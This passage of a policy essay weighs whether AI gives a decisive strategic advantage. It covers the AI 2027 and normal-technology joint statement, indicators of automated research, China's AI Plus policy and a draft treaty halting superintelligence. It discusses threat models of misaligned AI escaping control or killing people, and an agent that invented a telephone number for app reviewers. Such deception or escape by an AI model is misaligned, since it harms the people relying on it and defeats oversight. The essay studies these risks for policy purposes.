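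A believer can also point to chips, where the lag is longer. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. OpenAI planned to give its research intern about eight times as much computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If automated research depends mostly on computing power, a follower five months behind in models could be years behind in research. Kimi K3 is the obvious counterexample, but Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, says Moonshot trained it on American chips that it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence of weak enforcement as much as of Chinese technological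 progress.

The doubter has the better case about the models of 2026. They were dangerous, but their developers' leads were short and nobody turned those leads into dominance. The spread of a capability makes dominance less of a worry, but each new holder could misuse the model or fail to control it, and an open-weight model makes both possible for everyone at once.

The comparison also covers only systems that outsiders could test. The dates in the table are when companies announced their models, which they may have used internally for months beforehand. A developer that came to believe that a lead could be decisive would have strong reason to stop publishing and selling its best work. The public lag would then reflect only what the leaders chose to release, and governments would need inspectors inside the companies to track the actual lag.

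## A joint statement by authors who disagree about the threshold

The tests of 2026 did not settle whether a decisive threshold exists, so a negotiator may have to look for measures that believers and doubters can both accept. Some of the best-known writers on each side had already looked for such measures in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in eleven points that Asterisk published in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor signed it for the doubters, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for the believers. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought them together.

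*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research. An American company reaches superintelligence within about a year, with China only months behind because it has stolen the company's model weights. In one ending, the race continues and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, keeps its AI under human control.

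In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the year in the title was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, and that nearly everyone on the team thought it was one of the most likely years. It was not a firm prediction, and by the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035.

The statement began at a closed workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini went there to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find few, although they still disagreed greatly about the long term. Carlini drafted a text from these and other conversations, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

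### Forecasts that both camps make

Three of the eleven points are forecasts. The signatories think AI may match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited for their leading models of 2025. They also think AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, and that the most advanced kind of AGI will probably not arrive before that year. Finally, they expect AI to be at least as important as the internet.

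The first two forecasts are mostly about what is possible, so neither side committed to much by agreeing to them. Agreeing to the date was a firmer commitment, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen write that they did so "only barely".

The benchmark forecast has held up well so far. In spring 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks and was close to saturating several of their replacements. Both camps predicted this, so it favours neither. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high score is weak evidence of how easily AI could do the underlying job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other camp accepts that scores exaggerate practical usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

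### Strong AGI as the dividing line

The agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which the signatories define as AI systems that learn, adapt to new situations, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

Both camps agree that before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology that speeds up research, though not dramatically, and spreads gradually through the economy. They also agree that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

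This second point is a smaller concession by Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because much of it follows from the definition. A system as reliable and adaptable as the best humans has already overcome many of the obstacles that they expect to slow AI's spread.

The authors still disagree about whether anyone could build such a system soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory could build one just by enlarging its models. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so building one would require long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could be done. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research, and think it more likely than not that this will happen within a decade.

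Both camps can therefore sign, and agree on the conditional claim, while expecting different futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both think there is a 95 percent chance that strong AGI would be abnormal if it arrived within a decade. If one camp puts the chance of its arriving that soon at 60 percent and the other at 2 percent, the first expects an upheaval with a probability of 57 percent and the second with a probability of about 2 percent.

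The agreement also shows that the treaty example above oversimplified Narayanan and Kapoor's position. On AI that can do AI research, they resemble the doubting state C. On strong AGI, their answer depends on the date. They would conclude that their framework had failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but think the framework might still be useful if it arrived slowly. An early arrival would therefore itself be a reason for them to raise *d*. To learn what such a doubter thinks, a diplomat has to ask about a particular capability by a particular date.

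Even so, calling strong AGI "not normal" is a weaker claim than calling it "decisive". The eleven points do not commit Narayanan and Kapoor to the view that strong AGI would give one state lasting dominance or escape human control. They agreed that their theory would no longer apply, which leaves open what would replace it.

### The shared policies

The other six points mainly concern policy. Both camps say that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. They would not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.

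Both camps would require developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get legal safe harbours. Governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry, evaluate models that bear on national security, and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide themselves. Both camps also favour spreading AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.

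The last point concerns an "intelligence explosion" in which automated research produces rapid gains that nobody outside the company knows about. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but they agree that rapid secret gains would be dangerous and that governments should watch for them. Both camps want companies to publish information about capability trends, safety incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models.

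One camp would drop some of these shared positions sooner than the other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. They also think alignment becomes essential for strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail against superhuman systems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping.

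Neither a cap nor a halt is on the list. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and so needs an unusually strong justification: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A cap on training would show the first sign and, where the fear is misuse, the second, but it would not show the third if a legislature approved it. They also argue that nuclear controls worked, to some extent, because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

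The AI Futures Project has no such objection in principle and would welcome a longer pause, but its team found it hard to describe governments agreeing to one. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that they tried for a while to write an ending to *AI 2027* that would still turn out well if solving alignment took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown. They gave up because they could not make the necessary international politics realistic.

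### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Before the statement appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized", meaning that the parties agree on what to do but for different reasons. For example, one neighbour might want to preserve a marsh for its birds and another because it prevents floods, and both can vote for the same bylaw.

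In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using such agreements in AI policy to address a different division, between researchers who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and those who worry about much more advanced AI. They recommend the method when a disagreement looks unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute over a threshold meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is part of the dispute. Stix and Maas acknowledge that anyone who proposes such an agreement already assumes the matter is urgent.

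One of their precedents is less helpful than it seems. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of scientists opposed to missile defences kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But according to Stix and Maas, the group also developed a new understanding of nuclear deterrence and passed it on to policymakers. They succeeded partly by persuading people of a theory, which a government stuck in a dispute over whether a decisive AI threshold exists would like to avoid doing.

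Stix and Maas warn that a badly written agreement may settle on principles too vague to guide action. Some of the eleven points are fairly concrete, such as independent audits during training, but others are closer to good intentions. Governments that are "on the lookout" for a secret intelligence explosion still have to decide what to do when they find one, and the two camps would probably disagree again about that.

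The signatories also had an easier task than governments would have. They are analysts who don't compete for territory or markets. Signing didn't require them to stop doing anything, and they didn't need inspectors to check that the others kept their word. States negotiating similar terms, as the United States and China have begun to do, would have to worry that disclosure helps a rival and that the rival is hiding something.

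No one signed on behalf of the dominance doctrine either. Kokotajlo and his colleagues mainly fear loss of control, so they lose nothing if companies publish more about their progress. But a government seeking lasting dominance would lose a great deal, because a small lead is unlikely to widen unless the leader keeps its discoveries secret. Agreement between people who fear losing control and people who expect no threshold is therefore little evidence of whether such a government would accept the same terms.

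For people who expect a threshold, the shared policies may also be too weak. In *AI 2027*, for example, the government becomes closely involved with the leading company, and an employee resigns and gives the *New York Times* a memo listing the signs of misalignment. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down. In the first ending, the committee knows about the danger but keeps racing because China is close behind. Transparency and official expertise give the committee a chance to decide well, but no way to stop China.

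In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect even the easy policies to be very hard to carry out, and that if governments cannot manage these, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. This is a fair reply, since auditors, inspectors and technical experts would be useful to any government that later decided to enforce a cap. But if the threshold is close, as some people think, governments may not have time to build institutions by starting with the easy policies.

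### When the condition seems close

Agreements of this kind can also be brittle. Stix and Maas point out that parties who skip the underlying argument may not know where their agreement ends. The joint statement is better than most here because the signatories name strong AGI in advance as the limit of their agreement, but they may not agree on when they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people could identify AGI even afterwards, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen note in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. One camp could therefore decide that the normal period had ended while the other thought it would last for decades more.

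In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this appeal assumes the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

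That same month, Narayanan (2026) explained in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, why he was not especially worried about recursive self-improvement. He called his framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This is consistent with the joint statement he signed in November, but the agreement still depends on an event that many people inside the companies, unlike him, thought was near.

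### Measuring which future is approaching

The signatories promised to keep working on metrics that would show in advance which camp is right. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the July workshop, explains that this is difficult because both camps can explain away evidence against them. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one camp sees a lack of general intelligence, while the other sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the first camp suspects that it has taken over only the tasks that are easy to specify, while the second sees growing momentum.

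Besides feedback loops and bottlenecks, Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which automation keeps creating a need for new kinds of human work. Research might then move very fast while people remained essential, so speed alone would not show that a runaway process had begun.

They propose fourteen indicators. The table takes four of them and infers from each camp's arguments what it should expect to see.

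| Indicator | If *AI 2027* is broadly right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | AI needs little new data | Each field needs a lot of its own data |
| Work left for human researchers | Shrinks towards nothing | Changes but does not run out |
| Pace of AI research | Keeps accelerating | Speeds up until a bottleneck holds it |
| Gap between companies' internal and public models | Grows | Changes little |

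Learning is probably the most useful of these for the dispute over whether the threshold exists. If the systems that automated AI research could also master medicine or manufacturing from a few examples, much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would disappear. Toner and colleagues note that delay could also come from experiments that people have to do one after another, so fast learning would not settle the dispute by itself.

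Warning signs may appear late. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy. They think AI may show little progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before it automates everything. Hiring could change even later, after AI has sidelined the researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined Toner and others in a project called CRUX, which tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks instead of benchmarks. Its 17 founding researchers expect different things from AI, but none of the *AI 2027* signatories is among them. In the first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which needed human help. It lost track of where it had stored the login details, and it made up a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. The whole test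 cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app.

A later experiment was more relevant to the dispute. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they had given agents six days to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents were poor judges of what was worth publishing and were slow to abandon dead ends.

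This fits the normal-technology view, but two papers are a small sample. *AI 2027* also describes AI mastering programming before research, so both camps could have predicted the result. Telling the two views apart would require knowing how long research judgment takes to follow programming, which a single experiment cannot measure.

The best evidence on that question is inside the AI companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on CSET's findings and recommends that each company publicly disclose how far it has automated its research and any incidents along the way. The transparency laws Europe and California had passed by the start of 2026 required little of this, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may choose which figures to release based on what will attract investors.

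## China's policy of spreading AI through the economy

China is the usual example of a state that treats AI as infrastructure. Even Eric Schmidt, a co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy", has argued, together with Selina Xu, that AGI distracts American technology companies while China concentrates on near-term applications, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. China's published plans fit that description well, but they reveal less about whether its leaders expect a decisive threshold. Chinese companies, scholars and local governments disagree about AGI.

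### Targets for adoption

In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's cabinet, the State Council, told every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and global cooperation. The policy, "AI Plus" for short, covers crop breeding, care for the elderly, and bidding for public contracts.

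The policy calls for AI to be broadly integrated into the six fields by 2027, with adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent. By 2030, adoption should exceed 90 percent and AI should be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China should have fully become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". None of these targets concerns how capable China's best model is or how it compares with an American one.

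The 70 percent adoption target is vaguer than it looks. The State Council does not define what the 70 percent is a percentage of, and it counts cars, phones, household appliances and wearables as smart devices. The Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), ends its list of things to count with a word meaning "and so on". A family that bought a new phone might count towards the target without using AI for anything important.

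Local governments have nevertheless adopted the number and tried to beat it. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims for 70 percent in 2026, a year early, and 80 percent in 2027. The city's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. A separate national policy for factories from January 2026, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model enterprises, specialized AI for every industrial sector, and three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing.

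China's 15th Five-Year Plan guides policy from 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the plan of 2021. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". Such an advantage in using AI falls far short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The plan mentions AGI in only one clause, about exploring pathways towards "general AI", in a passage that also covers agents, robots and more efficient training.

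Abroad, the State Council presents AI as an "international public good". It promises to make technology open-source and accessible, to cooperate on computing power, data and talent, and to help developing countries build their own capacity. China made a similar offer a month earlier in its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

### What a treaty would cost

A government that judges its AI policy by adoption needs chips to run models for users as well as to train them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 70 percent adoption and a million AI chips, with 200,000 used for training and 800,000 for running models. A treaty that halved its training would free 100,000 chips for users. A treaty that froze its total at a million would hurt much more if the country aimed for 90 percent adoption, because running the models would then take about 1.03 million chips, assuming each user needed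 as much computing as before. The country would miss its target even if it gave up training altogether. More efficient software could close the gap, though agents that work for hours at a time could widen it.

A cap on training alone might suit a country that trails the frontier. If negotiators set it near the level of the best American models, it would stop American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. China would have more reason to object to a cap below the level of its existing models. It would also have reason to object to a loosely worded ban on automated research, because science is the first of the six AI Plus fields and the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries. To avoid that objection, a halt to AI systems that improve AI would have to exempt other automated science.

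Energy matters for the same reason as chips. The five-year plan calls for placing data centres and green electricity together, scheduling computing power nationwide, and lowering its cost for small firms. Inspectors monitoring large data centres would therefore be monitoring a system that serves ordinary businesses.

Restrictions on open models would also hurt China economically. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work and Chinese projects to have international influence. According to CSIS, cheap models help Chinese companies enter developing economies and earn revenue there later. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) adds that when foreign developers build on Chinese models, Chinese tools and cloud services may spread with them. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models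 would threaten this business. However, Chorzempa notes that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models, so the commitment to openness may not be permanent.

Some Chinese scholars already object to broad security controls. According to aisafetychina's May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services as security matters. She supports cooperation on high-risk problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. She might therefore support a narrow treaty but not a general licensing system.

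### AGI in Chinese plans and companies

CNAS considers four interpretations of what is happening in China to examine whether the country is pursuing AGI, and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case that China's ambitions go beyond spreading AI through the economy. It argues that the Communist Party is pursuing frontier research and diffusion together. Some of its evidence is hard to dismiss. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities. Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in April 2025, with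 subfields that include brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI.

Other evidence in the article is weaker. The article treats AI Plus as an AGI policy because the State Council wants agents and large models everywhere, but a country can install agents everywhere without expecting any of them to match a capable human at most tasks. It also cites "general AI" competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui. Winners in Anhui could get subsidies, sometimes worth millions, for projects they set up in the province, which gives companies good reason to put "general" in the name of an ordinary product.

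Part of the disagreement is about translation. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina collection that the Chinese term in the five-year plan, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose" AI and emphasizes the range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasize human-like intelligence. She also notes that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which suggests a long-term interest more than an urgent project. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He and the Jamestown Foundation draw opposite conclusions from the same phrase.

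Company leaders are less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has publicly said he hopes to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and said that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Such statements also help Wu sell cloud computing, just as they help American companies raise money. Still, the ambition is not confined to the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as playing "a different game" from the American one while rushing to build world-class models.

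Spreading AI through the economy might also be a path to AGI. *American Affairs* describes a Chinese school of thought which holds that language models will fall short however large they become, and that the better route is through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that projects in Wuhan expose AI to real-world problems partly to reach general AI. If this approach works, a factory full of learning robots would be both AI deployment and AGI research. A treaty that limited only large training runs would not cover it, and it would be a mistake to take the robots as proof that China had no interest in AGI.

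### Chinese scholars on catastrophic risk

Several Chinese scholars describe dangers that do not fit the comparison of AI to electricity. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian writes that better AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike systems could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear deterrent. Taking away a rival's second-strike capability then becomes "both a possibility and a temptation", and the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear something similar. Qi thinks AI could upset the nuclear balance and recommends no-first-use pledges, but he does not predict that anyone will achieve lasting dominance.

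Others worry more about losing control of AI. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy institute, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. According to aisafetychina, the institute warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. At the Munich Security Conference in February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic risks.

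Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, but he wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for its use there. His proposal would prohibit particular uses, so it does not commit him to a cap. He does include loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that no country can handle alone.

These views are not official policy. Some of the scholars take part in regular unofficial talks with Americans about AI risks, so they probably think about catastrophe more than provincial officials who have to meet AI adoption targets. Still, an American negotiator who raised the subject would find Chinese experts who understand it and have their own reasons for concern.

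### Whether China leads in adoption

Even if diffusion decides contests between great powers, as Ding's theory holds, nobody has shown that China is winning. CSIS compares three surveys of AI use, one by McKinsey, one by Microsoft, and one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
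| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organizations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in the first survey, level with the United States in the second, and behind it in the third. The SAS survey's own results are mixed, since slightly more American organizations had fully implemented the technology. Microsoft's percentages imply that China has far more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States.

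China's advantage is clearer in machinery. It had about 2 million industrial robots at work in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States. But it lags in cloud computing, which lets a company use AI without buying its own hardware. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer puts cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred their own data centres, which leaves many small sites competing for scarce chips.

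Open models make the comparison even harder. The American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, which counts as American adoption of AI but is also a success for Chinese export policy.

### Three explanations

A government might put diffusion first because its officials expect no decisive threshold, because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, or because it wants to keep attention away from other work. Different ministries may have different reasons. Ordinary economic problems would also justify much of AI Plus. The five-year plan acknowledges weak demand, pressure on jobs and a changing population. Ben Murphy of CSET writes in the DigiChina collection that a large share of China's scientific breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes, and that companies struggle to turn them into products.

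A government can want AI used throughout its economy whether or not it expects a decisive threshold, so a diffusion policy is weak evidence of what it believes. Chorzempa finds, for example, that the American AI Action Plan also aims to speed up adoption and supports open models, while seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Some direct evidence suggests that influential people in China doubt that a decisive AI threshold exists. American Affairs suggests that the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, an idea that the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee popularized in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lu describes China's approach as a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which AGI is a capability to build into national development rather than a single end point. He still expects AGI to reshape economies and perhaps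 the international balance of power, so doubting the threshold is compatible with believing that the stakes are high.

Much of the other evidence concerns when people expect AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* reports that most delegates at China's annual political meetings saw AGI as a distant goal. A year earlier, some delegates had cheered for an all-out effort to reach it. A delegate who thinks AGI is distant may be like state B in the treaty example, in which case news of a breakthrough could quickly change that delegate's mind.

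The shortage of chips has influenced how China implements this policy. Schaefer argues that American export controls pushed planners to get more from existing hardware by sending work to underused data centres and moving companies onto shared clouds. Model developers have adapted too. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to each other, to save computation and memory. Charles Sun of Yale University thinks that a company short of computing power has good commercial reasons to give its models away and compete on efficiency. China also has less private money to draw on, with private AI investment in the United States about 23 times China's, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Fudan University.

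But scarcity cannot have created the infrastructure view, because Lee's book came out four years before the sweeping American chip controls began in 2022. China's caution about buying American chips is also hard to explain by scarcity alone. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By late that month Nvidia had delivered none. Donald Trump said that China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own chips.

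Fudan University's analysis gives less flattering reasons for the delay. The US government wanted a share of the revenue, American licensing was uncertain, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing also had an industry to protect, since Chinese chips already made up more than 41 percent of the domestic market for AI accelerators in 2025. These reasons make sense for a government that expects a long competition, whereas one that expected the first AGI to settle the competition within two or three years would probably have accepted bad terms and worried about dependence later. The episode therefore suggests that China's leaders do not think a decisive threshold is close, but it reveals little about whether they think one exists.

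The possibility that public policy hides other work, most obviously on military AI, is the hardest to test. AI Plus mentions national security only briefly, but Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces and that neither China nor the United States is likely to give ground on military AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warns that the United States and its allies cannot yet gather enough detail about Chinese research to make sound decisions, and that agreements based on trust would mean little without open access to scientific papers.

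However, China is open about its interest in general AI, as the institute in Beijing and the programme in Shanghai show. A secret project at the frontier would need many of the same scarce chips and engineers as DeepSeek or Alibaba. The shortage makes such a project harder to run, but it might also help conceal one, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies were short of chips because too few had been made or because the state had set some aside. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which could serve millions of users or train a frontier model. A government could switch a cluster between these uses faster than it could build one.

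The explanations would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed.

| Main reason for the policy | If good chips became plentiful | If automated AI research looked close |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not be decisive | Serve more users | Carry on much as before |
| AI will be decisive, but late | Serve more users for now | Turn to the frontier or to a treaty |
| Chips are too scarce to race | Train frontier models | Race if possible, otherwise seek a halt |
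| Other work needs cover | Supply that work first | Speed it up and resist inspection |

Governments in the third row would probably be the most interested in a treaty, because they would believe the prize exists but doubt they could win it. They would also have the strongest reason to leave once they could make enough chips of their own.

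## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, read by a state that expects no threshold

A government that wants AI in every factory and hospital might still sign a treaty against superintelligence, if the treaty left enough of that plan intact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft that such a government could compare with its plan. Published in November 2025, the draft has fifteen articles, with notes on nearly all of them. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization best known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They hoped that the United States and China would lead a coalition to adopt something similar, but conceded that neither government was worried enough to do so.

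The case for the draft treaty rests mainly on the risk of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem before somebody builds a superintelligence, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They also mention, as an extra reason for a halt, that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give a handful of people unrivalled power. In their main argument, the country that builds the system loses as much as everyone else. This argument offers nothing to a government that hopes to dominate through AI, and it leaves a government that expects AI to stay under control unsure of the treaty's purpose.

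### The limits

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It measures chip stocks against the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Activity | Level | Rule above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
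| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Housing or networking chips together | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be at a declared, monitored site |

The ban on large new models would apply well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it. People could go on using those models, because many are already public and nobody could recall them. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone improving them much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

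The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small, unregistered cluster could therefore do modest work, but a banned training run would take too long to be useful.

Limits on computation weaken if researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would not have to report it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across small clusters, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Members could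 not fund, publish or teach anything in the prohibited category. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or industrial automation, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body could exempt some projects, such as self-driving cars, from the training ban.

Each state would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, gather them at declared sites and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, for instance with cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. If they could not rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and interview researchers. A state would have to open a site under suspicion to a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. American and Chinese intelligence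 agencies would also run their own checks.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A state could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to destroy or hand over its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

### What a doubter would keep, lose and suspect

Much of a policy like China's AI Plus would survive the treaty. Hospitals and factories could keep running their existing models, and most could adapt them freely. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight in use for each token (a fragment of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so a hospital group could train it on about 45 billion tokens of medical records, more text than most organizations have, before reaching 10²² FLOP.

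Some clauses might even help China, which now faces American export controls, because sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger data centres and use them remotely, but Chinese planners already want companies to move to shared clouds. Private companies could still own their chips.

The main loss would be the next generation of general-purpose models, which might be cheaper to run and reliable enough for work that current models cannot do. This loss would be greatest for a state that expects rapid but harmless progress, and small for one that expects little from the next decade of research.

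Under the draft, a country behind the frontier, as China was by some months in mid-2026, would also stay behind. American companies could keep selling access to their stronger models, while Chinese companies could not train anything to match them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks, but a Chinese reader would notice how much of that lead the United States kept. China would have the same problem in chipmaking, because any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need both American and Chinese consent, and the research ban would stop Chinese firms from closing the gap through their own research.

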